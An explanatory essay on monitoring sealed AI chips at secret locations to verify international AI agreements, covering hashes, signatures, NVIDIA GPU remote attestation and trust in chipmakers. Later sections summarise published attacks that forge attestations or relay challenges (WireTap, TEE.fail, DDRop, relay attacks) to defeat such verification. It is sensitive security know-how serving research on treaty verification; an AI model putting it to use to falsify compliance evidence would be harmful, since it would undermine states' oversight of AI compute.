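# Monitoring AI hardware continuously without knowing where it is

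## The proposal: sealed AI hardware monitored from afar at a secret location

Monitoring AI hardware at an undisclosed location is a proposed way to verify international AI agreements. Two states inspect a set of AI chips together and seal them in a container. The owner then moves the container wherever it likes, and the other state continuously monitors what the chips do through signed messages. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes the idea with militaries in mind, so that a state could show that even its most sensitive AI hardware follows agreed rules without telling a rival where it is.

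Verification here means any process by which the members of an agreement assess one another's compliance. The Prover owns the hardware and wants to show that it is complying with the rules. The Verifier wants to know whether the Prover is complying. Under a treaty between rival states, each state may play both roles. States hesitate to accept limits that they can't check on the other side, and new verification methods have made agreements possible before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 succeeded partly because of equipment that let the United States check the missiles leaving a Soviet facility. Work on that equipment began years before the treaty was signed.

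### Why look at chips, and why hide them

An AI system depends on data, algorithms and computing hardware (compute). Anyone can copy data and algorithms without leaving much trace, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Specialized AI chips also far outperform ordinary processors, although Harack and colleagues concede that the best consumer graphics cards come close. The supply is finite, so every chip a state accounts for leaves fewer for forbidden work.

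Proposals for AI agreements therefore tend to start from the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends locating the chips at one point in time, through declarations and inspections or by watching the factories, and then monitoring them with cameras or with security features on the chips themselves. In its article on chip use, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network activity, so that the parties can tell whether anyone is using chips for prohibited large-scale training. Such monitoring is simplest when the Verifier knows where the chips are.

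A military that regards its chips as a crucial part of its power has good reason to refuse that, because a list of their locations would also be a list of targets. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guard had picked the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore the data held only at two of the damaged sites. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that the cloud runs on buildings that "have an address". In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex. Connor Martin, in the Council on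 Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, attributes the vulnerability of data centers to their size, their fixed locations and the way their systems depend on one another.

Armed forces have begun to respond by using mobile data centers. TechRadar's *Palantir debuts 'war' data center in a container* describes how Palantir and the hardware company Armada are deploying data centers to combat zones in standard shipping containers, with Nvidia's B300 AI chips inside. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the US Navy has run one of Armada's units aboard a warship. The physical form that the proposal needs therefore already exists, but these products are not designed around verification by a rival. They are marketed as able to work in complete isolation from outside networks, whereas a monitored container has to keep communicating with the outside.

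### Hashes, signatures, challenges and commitments

The proposal replaces the inspector's eyes with cryptography, and it needs only a few basic tools.

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, returns 256 bits whether the input is a single word or an entire AI model. The same input always gives the same string, and changing one character of the input gives an unrelated string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 string, or to recover an unpredictable input from its string.

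A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The device keeps the private key secret, and anyone may hold the public key. To sign a message, the device hashes it and combines the hash with the private key. The Verifier uses the public key to check that the signature matches the message. A valid signature shows that the message is unchanged and that someone or something with access to the private key signed it. It does not show whether the message is true or where the key is.

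The Prover could record a week of signed messages and play them back later. To prevent this, the Verifier sends a challenge, which is a long random number that it has never used before, and the device must sign that number and return it promptly. Because the number is new, no old recording contains the right answer. Harack and colleagues envisage sending these challenges, which they call liveness pings, every few seconds.

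A commitment fixes data now so that the Verifier can check them later. The Prover takes a record *m*, adds a secret random number *r*, and sends the Verifier only the hash *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*). When the Prover later reveals *r* and *m*, the Verifier recomputes the hash and compares it with *c*. If the Prover has swapped the record, the hashes will differ. Without *r*, the Verifier could work out *m* early when there are only a few possible records. If *m* could only be "training" or "inference", for example, the Verifier could hash both words and see which one matched *c*.

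Commitments also make sampling possible. The Prover can commit to millions of records, and the Verifier can then choose a small number at random to examine. If 1 percent of the records contain a violation, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95. The Verifier still has to recognize the violation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a whole data center. Its design taps every data-carrying cable between an AI cluster and the outside world and hashes everything that passes. An auditor can later select hashes and require the Prover to send the matching data to a facility that checks them without exposing their contents.

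### From the inspection hall to the hiding place

The container scheme of Harack and colleagues starts at a hardware verification facility, a site that both parties have inspected and jointly secure. There, engineers from both sides establish exactly what equipment is going into the container and how it is connected. They work together because neither side could trust a test that the other ran in private, since an outsider cannot easily tell testing from tampering. Taking turns does not generally solve this problem, because one party always handles the hardware last.

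The parties then close the enclosure. The security boundary is either the shipping container's shell or a layer within it. It encloses one or more pods, which are groups of dozens to hundreds of AI chips that work together. The proposal uses shipping containers because they are generic, mobile and common, which is also why some militaries hide weapons in them. A container is large enough for a useful amount of computing but small enough not to need rare infrastructure that might reveal its location.

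Before the container leaves, the parties switch on the data streams. Chips, pods, network switches, monitoring equipment and the enclosure as a whole can each have a separate signing key. A well-resourced state might steal one key given enough time. Defeating several independent systems without setting off any alarm should be much harder, so the proposal calls for running the streams in parallel.

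The Prover then takes the container to a place that only it knows. All the container's traffic passes through network equipment that the Prover runs, so the Verifier receives the messages without seeing where they came from. The Prover can cut this connection at any time, but the Verifier would notice. Under the proposal, the agreement could require the container to come back for reinspection if it loses contact for *X* seconds. The proposal does not specify *X*.

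To allow a detailed check of what the chips computed without revealing the Prover's secrets, the streams can carry commitments, which the Prover later opens inside a neutral data center that both parties have verified. Software that both sides have reviewed checks that the data match the commitments and comply with the rules, and each side sees only the result. Harack and colleagues doubt that a military would accept commitments covering every byte, so they also consider weaker arrangements. In one, containers may perform only inference (running a finished model), and all major training takes place in large data centers at known locations. A state that started to leave the agreement would expose its training sites to attack, but at least some of its mobile inference capacity would very probably survive a first strike, which makes striking first somewhat less tempting.

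Sealing also complicates routine maintenance. AI chips fail often, and nobody is allowed to open the container to replace one. The Prover must either install spare capacity and tolerate the failures or bring the whole unit back to the inspection facility.

The paper calls the approach "highly speculative until further work has been done". It is more optimistic about ordinary data centers, where it suggests that a few years of serious effort could make rules on AI verifiable. It also says that everything depends on unbroken roots of trust, the secret keys held in hardware that make the signatures credible. A later article, *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), warns against betting that current versions of confidential computing, the existing technology for keeping code and data hidden from a machine's own operator, would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. *Verifying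 International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the design and manufacture of tamper-proof server enclosures among the open research problems.

### Location relative to the enclosure

The proposal sounds paradoxical because "knowing where the hardware is" can refer to its absolute location, which is a point on the map, or its relative location, which is its position with respect to a space that both parties have verified and keep under watch. In the container scheme, the Verifier knows that a certain chip is in the second rack of a certain container, but not whether that container is in a harbor or a forest. Harack and colleagues connect this with what they call logical location, meaning that a state or another known body answers publicly for a chip and can back up its claims about it.

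Relative location is enough to enforce many rules. A rule against training a model on these chips, for example, applies wherever the chips are. But the scheme as described could not enforce a rule that forbids certain chips in a certain country, because that requires knowing where the chips are. Existing location-verification methods could provide this information. Since a signal cannot travel faster than light, a chip that answers a challenge very quickly must be close to the device that sent it. However, a military using the scheme would want to keep the chips' location secret.

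Because the Verifier doesn't know the container's absolute location, it has to ask the Prover to bring the container in for inspection when something looks wrong. At a known data center, it could ask to send inspectors instead.

### The six premises

The claim that the Verifier can monitor the hardware without knowing its location depends on six premises. Suppose state A (the Prover) and state B (the Verifier) have agreed on the inference-only rule, and A has declared a container with two racks of 72 chips each.

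1. The enclosure held what the Prover declared when the parties sealed it. If a third rack stood behind a false wall, B would receive faultless reports on 144 chips while another 72 trained a forbidden model. The hidden part could be far smaller than a rack: no known method can image all the transistors of a leading chip without destroying it.

2. The signing keys exist only inside the enclosure. If A kept copies, a computer in a government office could answer every challenge while A's engineers took the container apart.

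3. Nobody has altered the enclosure since. A might leave the keys untouched, cut through the floor and run a new cable from the racks to a network that B does not monitor. The signatures would remain valid, and B would go on trusting a box that was no longer the one it had inspected.

4. The streams report truthfully what the chips compute. Even with the right contents, safe keys and intact walls, faulty or dishonest software could log a training run as a long series of ordinary queries. B would then hold a properly signed record of something that never happened.

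5. The streams do not reveal the location. If a pattern in the sensor readings narrowed the search to one naval base, B would still learn that A was keeping the rule, but A would have lost the secrecy for which it accepted the scheme.

6. The Prover has accounted for its hardware outside the enclosure. A could run the container impeccably and train the forbidden model on 10,000 chips in a hall that B has never heard of.

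Unlike the others, the last premise cannot be established by improving the container. A state can show what a declared object is doing far more easily than it can show that no undeclared object exists. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking declared computing and searching for undeclared computing as separate tasks. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes detecting hidden facilities as a critical challenge for agreements that restrict AI development.

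Five of the premises protect the Verifier from deception: those about the contents, the keys, the integrity of the enclosure, the truth of the reports and the hardware elsewhere. The premise about location protects the Prover from attack. The joint inspection also protects the Prover, because B's engineers have handled equipment bound for A's military and could have planted a transmitter in it.

These interests conflict because more sensors and finer readings give B both better evidence that nobody has touched the container and more information about where it is. For example, a vibration sensor that picks up a drill against the container wall will also pick up trains passing outside.

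## What a remote attestation proves

Under Premise 2, the signing keys exist only inside the enclosure. The most developed way to use such keys is remote attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity and the code it has loaded, and a distant party checks the signature. Harack and colleagues note that this works even when the Verifier does not know where the device is. Remote attestation depends on a root of trust that the manufacturer builds into the hardware.

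Commercial AI chips can already perform remote attestation. NVIDIA introduced it for GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual kind of AI chip) with the H100, as part of its version of confidential computing. NVIDIA has published little about how this works. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced the design together by adding monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source driver and comparing the results with its patents. The same group extended this work in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026).

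### One attestation of an NVIDIA chip

In the factory, NVIDIA burns a private key, called the device identity key, into microscopic fuses on the chip. Each chip has its own key, nobody can change it later, and only a small security processor on the chip has access to it. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI*, NVIDIA writes that it keeps the public key to issue the chip's certificate.

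A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain holder. Gu and colleagues found a chain of five certificates. NVIDIA's root key signs the certificate for the chip model, and the chip model's key signs the certificate for the unit that provisions individual chips. That unit's key signs the certificate for the chip's identity key, which in turn signs the certificate for a fifth key, used to sign the reports. Anyone who trusts the root certificate can follow the signatures down to a single chip.

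When the chip starts up, it runs code that nobody can alter after manufacture. Each stage of startup checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, before running it. The chip also hashes its firmware and settings to produce what are called measurements. It combines its fused secret with some of these measurements to compute the working key, called the attestation key.

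The signature checks at startup are not enough by themselves. Gu and colleagues explain that correctly signed firmware may still contain a security hole, that NVIDIA may have revoked it since, and that the machine's operator can change the security settings. The Verifier therefore has to check what the chip actually loaded.

The Verifier sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a report signed with the attestation key. The report contains 64 records and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. Each record contains the hash of one component or setting.

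The Verifier then makes several checks:

- It follows the certificate chain up to NVIDIA's root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
- It asks an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.
- It checks the signature on the report and confirms that the report answers the right challenge.
- It downloads NVIDIA's reference values, which are signed lists of the correct hashes for each version, and compares them with the hashes in the report. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

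The GPU's report covers only part of the system. An AI program starts on an ordinary processor (CPU), inside a virtual machine, which is a software-defined computer running on a physical one. The CPU reports on that virtual machine separately. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), which tested the generation after the H100, describes a remote party checking an Intel CPU's report together with the GPU's. The Verifier so relies on two roots of trust from two companies.

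The attestation also relies on NVIDIA's servers. Intel runs its own verification service, but it forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and cannot issue a combined result when NVIDIA's service is down. NVIDIA also lets customers check reports on their own computers, but their revocation data may be out of date.

### What follows from a valid report

Suppose the Verifier sends challenge *N* at noon and two seconds later receives measurements *M*, with a signature over *N* and *M* that matches the public half of key *K*. Someone or something able to use *K* must have signed *M* during those two seconds, because *N* did not exist before noon.

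That is all the cryptography proves. To conclude that a particular chip in the container is running approved firmware, the Verifier must assume that *K* exists only in that chip, that the chip measures its firmware correctly, and that the reference values belong to harmless firmware.

The report does not show where the chip is, because the Prover could forward a challenge to a chip elsewhere and send back its answer.

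A remote attestation also doesn't show whether anyone has copied the chip's key. Gloria Z points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) that anyone who has the key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports on any measurements without having the chip. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a CPU flaw named ÆPIC Leak made it possible to extract secrets and forge attestations using software alone.

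The measurements are hashes of firmware and settings, not of transistors, so a chip with an extra circuit could return the same hashes as a chip without one. The published information doesn't help much in telling them apart. When Gu and colleagues read through the H100's control registers (small storage cells that configure the chip) from outside, confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 fields still returned values. They could not determine what all of these fields were for, because NVIDIA does not document them. NVIDIA's own materials are also inconsistent about which of the chip's processors produces the attestation report.

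A report also describes the system at startup better than what happens afterwards. Gloria Z notes that an attacker who takes over the operating system after the measurement can replace programs or change settings. Settings that the measurement never covered are another danger, which the security firm Trail of Bits emphasized in an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. Gu and colleagues found a further weakness in the H100. The system encrypts the content of commands between CPU and GPU but leaves most of their metadata readable and changeable, so a hostile operator could reorder, repeat or drop commands.

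Finally, a valid report does not cover unattested hardware nearby. Baker and colleagues describe a cluster in which the Prover mixes compliant chips with chips that keep no records. The compliant chips would still produce valid reports while the others did unrecorded work. To prevent this, each chip could require a certificate from every chip it connects to. This requires attesting the network as well, and *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a user of NVIDIA's B300 system could not yet do so fully. The user could verify the CPU and the GPUs' confidential mode, but not the software that manages the links between GPUs or the routing tables in the switches. NVIDIA has since documented attestation for its sixth-generation NVLink switch chip and several network devices, which should narrow this gap.

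An operator could even run unreported work on an attested machine. Starting a second virtual machine with a different model would not affect the first virtual machine's report. Gloria Z estimates that diverting 1 percent of the computing power in a data center with 10,000 GPUs would be enough to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 100 days. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses that number of operations as its strict threshold.

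### Trust in the chipmaker

The Verifier can rely on key *K* only if it trusts everyone who could have copied the key, misused it or built a way around it. For an H100, that mostly means trusting NVIDIA.

| Role | Company | How it could defeat attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | NVIDIA | Add a circuit that leaks the key or signs false measurements |
| Foundry | TSMC | Alter the circuits during production |
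| Key provisioner | NVIDIA | Keep a copy of the private key, or certify a key that is in no chip |
| Firmware signer | NVIDIA | Sign harmful firmware and publish its hashes as reference values |
| CPU maker | Intel or AMD | Do any of these things to the CPU that reports on the virtual machine |

Harmful firmware is especially hard to detect because firmware takes part in its own measurement. Baker and colleagues warn that it could hide its malicious properties. To rule this out, inspectors might have to examine the physical memory that holds the first startup code.

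The joint inspection in the container scheme solves part of the problem. While the chips are still in the inspection hall, state B can record each one's public identity key and later reject reports from any other chip. This would defeat the collusion described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, in which a manufacturer and a spy agency obtain valid attestations for a fake device and add it to a network. The two states can also agree on exact firmware versions and store the reference values themselves, so state B no longer needs to get them from NVIDIA's servers. But no test in the hall can show that a private key has no second copy, because the chip would answer every challenge correctly whether or not a copy existed.

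This risk is tolerable in ordinary commerce, since a bank renting GPUs has little reason to fear that NVIDIA is conspiring against it, but rival states have to consider that possibility. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the supply chain for AI chips is concentrated in a few companies, mostly in countries allied with the United States. If the United States sealed NVIDIA chips in a container, China would have to believe that the US government had never obtained the keys from NVIDIA, which is under US jurisdiction.

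If China were the Prover and used NVIDIA chips, the United States would have less reason to worry about copied keys, but China would have to consider whether the chips contained a hidden function that served American intelligence. If China used chips from Huawei, which has also worked on confidential computing, the United States would have to trust a company in the Prover's own country. Gloria Z thinks that relying only on chipmakers based in one country is probably unacceptable for a treaty.

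Besides NVIDIA, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists TSMC, Micron and Intel as suppliers that must not have introduced vulnerabilities, and suggests that establishing mutual confidence could take years of collaboration. Researchers have little experience with such a broad threat. Baker and colleagues note that work on hardware security often assumes a dishonest manufacturer but an honest designer, whereas a treaty must account for the possibility that the designer, manufacturer and user are all working together against the Verifier.

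### Why inspectors can't simply look

A leading-edge chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and every known way to image all of them destroys the chip. Harack and colleagues describe one method, though they are unsure how feasible it is. Inspectors could photograph the top layer with a scanning microscope, strip it off, and repeat the process for each layer below. There is no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so finding nothing wrong with the destroyed chip does not show that the chips that go into the container are sound.

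Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about destructive testing. Their report proposes stripping and scanning a random sample of chips, as the semiconductor industry already does to investigate failures and patent disputes. Inspectors could save time by stripping many copies in parallel, each down to a different layer, or by scanning only the part that handles security. They would then need to check that the scanned layout matches the declared design, which the report lists as an open research problem.

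Sampling works better the more altered chips the Prover needs. Suppose state A delivers 154 chips, state B destroys 10 at random, and the remaining 144 go into the container. If A has altered half of the chips, and B can recognize an altered chip, B has a more than 99.9 percent chance of finding at least one. If A has altered only one, the chance is 10/154, or about 6.5 percent. One altered chip may be enough for A. Harack and colleagues give the example of a single modified chip that gives an outsider access to unencrypted data inside a whole pod.

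However, A would need the keys of all 144 chips to imitate the entire container from somewhere else. If it planned to get them through a hidden circuit in each chip, inspecting the sample would very probably reveal the circuit. But if someone at the factory had kept a list of the keys, every chip would match its design and the microscope would reveal nothing wrong. Sampling can therefore provide evidence about the silicon, but not about how the keys were handled.

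The two states could instead supervise the whole of chip design and production together. Harack and colleagues think this would allow efficient verification features in the fastest chips, if someone found a way to supervise the work without exposing trade secrets. Until then, they expect intense resistance from the companies involved and their home governments.

### Ways to rely less on the chipmaker

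One response is to publish the design of the root of trust so that both sides can study it. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already produce open designs for security hardware, and Gloria Z reports that some open designs have reached commercial products, including Chromebooks. Publishing the design makes it harder to hide a flaw in it, but someone still has to check that the manufactured chip matches the design. Baker and colleagues add that the open component could be a decoy, present on the chip but not in control of it.

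The chipmaker would also have to adopt the new component. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, the 144 chips for one container would cost about $4.3 million, so for a small military fleet, getting the new chip designed and manufactured would be harder than paying for it.

The states could also use chips simple enough for both sides to inspect. According to Harack and colleagues, single-layer chips with much larger features can be imaged reliably. These chips would perform worse, and the researchers expect the loss to be greatest for AI chips and the networking hardware that connects them, where recent progress has been fastest. A simple chip may be adequate for signing messages, but it would be a poor substitute for an H100 in running a large model. Nobody has yet established how complex a chip can be and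 still be inspected effectively after manufacture.

A and B could also accept a report only if it is signed by two keys, one that A trusts and one that B trusts. Current products offer limited support for this. NVIDIA (2025) does not allow other certificates on its external roots of trust, which are separate security chips that help to start a device safely. But NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a network processor, BlueField-3, with extra slots for customers' own certificate chains. An extra certificate helps against copying only if it belongs to a key that the chipmaker never had. If B certifies the key that NVIDIA installed, B's certificate also covers any existing copy of that key.

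B would therefore have to supply its own signing device or supervise the creation of a new key. If B supplies the device, A has reason to worry about what else it does, including whether it could hide messages in its signatures. Gloria Z mentions physically unclonable functions, which derive a chip's identity from tiny accidental differences in its manufacture, as a way to avoid trusting whoever supplied the key. Harack and colleagues caution that these functions may not be secure.

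A second signing key would also leave NVIDIA in charge of the firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest taking the authority to approve firmware away from the chipmaker and giving it to a party named in the agreement. Both sides could then produce the reference values together by simulating a correct startup. But every security update would need approval from a body outside the company that wrote it.

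The most far-reaching change is to stop relying on the AI chip for evidence about itself. In a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, a secure processor sits next to the AI chip and enforces the rules. The AI chip can then be as fast and opaque as its maker likes, because it lies outside the trust boundary, the set of components that must work as specified for the evidence to be valid. Baker and colleagues describe related devices that record network traffic or power use. Both states would vet a single, simple design, oversee its manufacture and take apart a random sample. A container needs perhaps a few hundred such devices, compared with millions for a whole country's data centers.

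In exchange, the Verifier has to infer what the chip is doing from the outside, which leaves a margin of error. Traffic between the individual AI chips is the most informative, but the connections there carry around a terabyte per second and are often proprietary or packaged together with the chip, so recording it would mean redesigning the hardware. Traffic between servers is easier to record but reveals less. Confidential computing is also an obstacle because it encrypts the data passing between GPUs, and the Verifier can learn little from encrypted traffic unless the Prover shares the keys with equipment that both sides trust.

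Even simple, dedicated security chips can be broken. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component for storing keys, despite its high security certification. Baker and colleagues still consider separate devices easier to secure, because the two states can design them for security from the start and replace them without replacing the AI chips.

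## Why physical possession of the hardware weakens attestation

Premise 2, that the signing keys exist only inside the enclosure, is hardest to ensure when the attacker owns the hardware. State A could work on its machines in private for months, using a government's staff and laboratories. Since 2025, researchers with far fewer resources have extracted signing keys and obtained false attestations that pass every check.

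Physical attacks have targeted trusted execution environments, the parts of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. On servers, Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. The CPU report that accompanies an NVIDIA GPU's attestation depends on one of these environments.

### Forged reports for less than $1,000

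In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that involve attaching a small device to a server's memory. According to Intel (2025), WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) then extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) presented a fourth attack.

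| Attack | Protection it broke | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | SGX, on servers with older DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A key for forging SGX reports |
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | A key for forging SGX and TDX reports, and other signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |
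| DDRop | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts | Valid TDX reports with false measurements |

The figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, and The Hacker News (2025) lists the products it affects. The figure for WireTap comes from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. According to the essay, WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes.

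Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from secondhand equipment and used it on an Intel machine with the highest trust status, "UpToDate". The key they extracted let them sign any SGX or TDX report on a machine with no protection.

They also used a report from a GPU in a different computer to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work without any protection. SecurityWeek quotes them explaining that NVIDIA's system relies on the CPU's protected virtual machine as its trust anchor, so breaking the CPU's protection also breaks the GPU's attestation.

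If A could forge the CPU's report on the virtual machine, it could train a forbidden model on the 144 declared chips in the container. B would still receive genuine reports from every GPU, along with a forged CPU report describing the approved inference software.

DDRop could deceive B even if nobody copied a key. De Meulemeester and colleagues started their own virtual machine and replaced the measurement of what it had loaded with the measurement of a legitimate machine. Intel's firmware then issued a valid report containing the false measurement. Premise 2 would still hold, but premise 4 would fail because the streams would no longer accurately reflect what the chips compute. Installing the device takes minutes, and the rest of the attack happens in software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first attack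 of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier ones could only read data from it.

Some attacks do not require opening the machine. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that lets whoever controls the host software forge valid AMD attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software-only attack, which extracted the secret seed behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. A perfect seal would not stop either attack if A kept control of the software underneath the virtual machines.

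### The chipmakers' answer

Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not meant to withstand these physical attacks. Intel said that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It had published this position in 2021, and it declined to register the attacks as vulnerabilities. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

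The exclusion exists because Intel gave up some of SGX's memory protection guarantees to cover more memory. An older version for personal computers had stronger protection but covered only 512 megabytes, while the server version covers up to a terabyte. This trade is defensible in a data center where an intruder would have to get past guards to touch a server.

Repairs will be slow because, according to Intel as cited by Chuang and colleagues, no update can fix the encryption hardware in current CPUs. Intel pointed to an optional integrity mode on its newer server processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but a year later DDRop produced false measurements in that mode too. The mode guards against tampering between virtual machines that use different encryption keys, but an attacker can still falsify the measurement of its own virtual machine, which is what A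 would want to do.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) judges that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026. *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Intel will replace SGX with TDX, but the TEE.fail and DDRop attacks broke TDX as well. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building protection against physical attacks into its silicon, but the change appears to apply to Versal Gen 2, a family of reprogrammable chips, not to the server CPUs that the researchers attacked.

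For now, Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected. B can't follow that advice in the usual way because A has the machine.

### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Someone with physical possession of the hardware may not need to break anything to defeat attestation. In a relay attack, a party passes a challenge to a device elsewhere and returns that device's answer as its own.

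Suppose the agreement lets A's military use only a model that both states have approved. Machine 1 is genuine and runs the approved model, but nobody uses it. The military instead does all its work on machine 2, which is in another building and runs a forbidden model. B connects to machine 2 and sends it a fresh challenge. Machine 2 forwards the challenge to machine 1, which signs it together with its measurements, and machine 2 sends the result back to B. The signature is valid, the challenge is new and the measurements match the approved software, so B wrongly concludes that machine 2 is running the approved model when the report actually describes machine 1.

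B's list of keys from the inspection hall would not prevent this if machine 1 were on it. A could also take a listed chip out of the container, install it elsewhere and forward B's challenges to it. The chip would still respond correctly, but B would no longer know even its relative location. B could try to measure the delay that the relay adds, but over a short distance this delay is very small.

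Linking the report to the connection does not necessarily prevent relays. The machine could include in its signed report a hash of the key that protects its connection with B, to show B which machine it is talking to. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection. None prevented relays in which a user verifies a legitimate server but encrypts data to a malicious one. The weakness affects products including Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp.

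Sakurai is more optimistic. Under that paper's assumptions, a relay against a well-designed connection succeeds only if a private key leaks, and a leak requires a physical attack. If that is right, a cloud provider's guards also protect its customers against relays. This result would do little to reassure B, since A can attempt a physical attack whenever it can get inside the container unnoticed.

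### Tying a report to a known site

Some researchers have responded by trying to prove where a machine is. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) points out that chipmakers leave physical protection to the host, but the attestation does not identify the host. A customer can check which code is running but cannot judge the risk of a physical attack. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* notes that the attestation looks the same whether the machine is in a large cloud data center or a garage. The problem matters to Flashbots because it runs services for the Ethereum blockchain on TDX machines, and its users often do not trust one another.

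The proposed solution is to tie each attestation to the site of a known provider. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, call their design Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It combines the chipmaker's root of trust with a second one belonging to the company that runs the data center. The second one sits in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip separate from the CPU. In the more demanding version, where the customer does not trust any of the host software, the design works as follows:

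1. When the server starts, it measures its host software and records the hashes in the TPM.
2. The server creates a signing key that works only if the recorded hashes match the approved software.
3. The protected virtual machine puts a hash of that key's public half into its own attestation report, which the CPU maker's certificates support.
4. The Verifier sends a fresh random number and receives two reports, one from each root of trust. It checks that both are new, that the hash in one matches the key that signed the other, and that their overlapping measurements agree. It also checks that the TPM's certificate comes from the cloud provider.

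Two servers running identical software produce identical measurements, so matching measurements cannot show which server produced them. The provider's certificate identifies the server. The other checks are meant to catch a host that runs the virtual machine on its own hardware and relays TPM responses from a machine in the cloud.

Rezabek and colleagues also prove that if the Verifier accepts the combined evidence, the virtual machine and the TPM-backed report come from the same physical machine. They do this by showing that no observer could distinguish the protocol from an idealized device that always attests correctly to its cloud location.

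The proof covers an attacker who controls all the host software and every message on the network. It assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware, so it would no longer apply if A could open the server. It also assumes that the chipmakers are honest and that the provider issues its certificates correctly. The cryptography therefore establishes that the two reports belong together, but the only evidence that the machine is in a guarded data center is the provider's statement.

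### Objections to Proof of Cloud

Sakurai objects that a TPM brings its own weaknesses, including an attack called TPM-Fail that requires no physical access. A physical TPM is also slow, taking about 550 milliseconds to produce a report. TEE Anchor does not use a TPM. Instead, the organization that runs a machine signs a certificate for the CPU's unique identifier, and the Verifier checks that the same identifier appears in the attestation. This adds about five milliseconds. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement works similarly.

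B's list of keys from the inspection hall serves much the same purpose as these certificates. But Sakurai explicitly assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the registered machines, whereas here A, the potential attacker, would store them.

*Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach's 2026 follow-up to DCEA, points out that Intel's endorsement shows who owns a machine but not whether someone has modified its host software. The paper also concedes that both designs provide only a snapshot and depend on the provider's inventory being accurate. A dishonest data center operator could move a registered machine to an uncontrolled location, where it could keep producing valid proofs until its endorsement expired or the provider updated its records.

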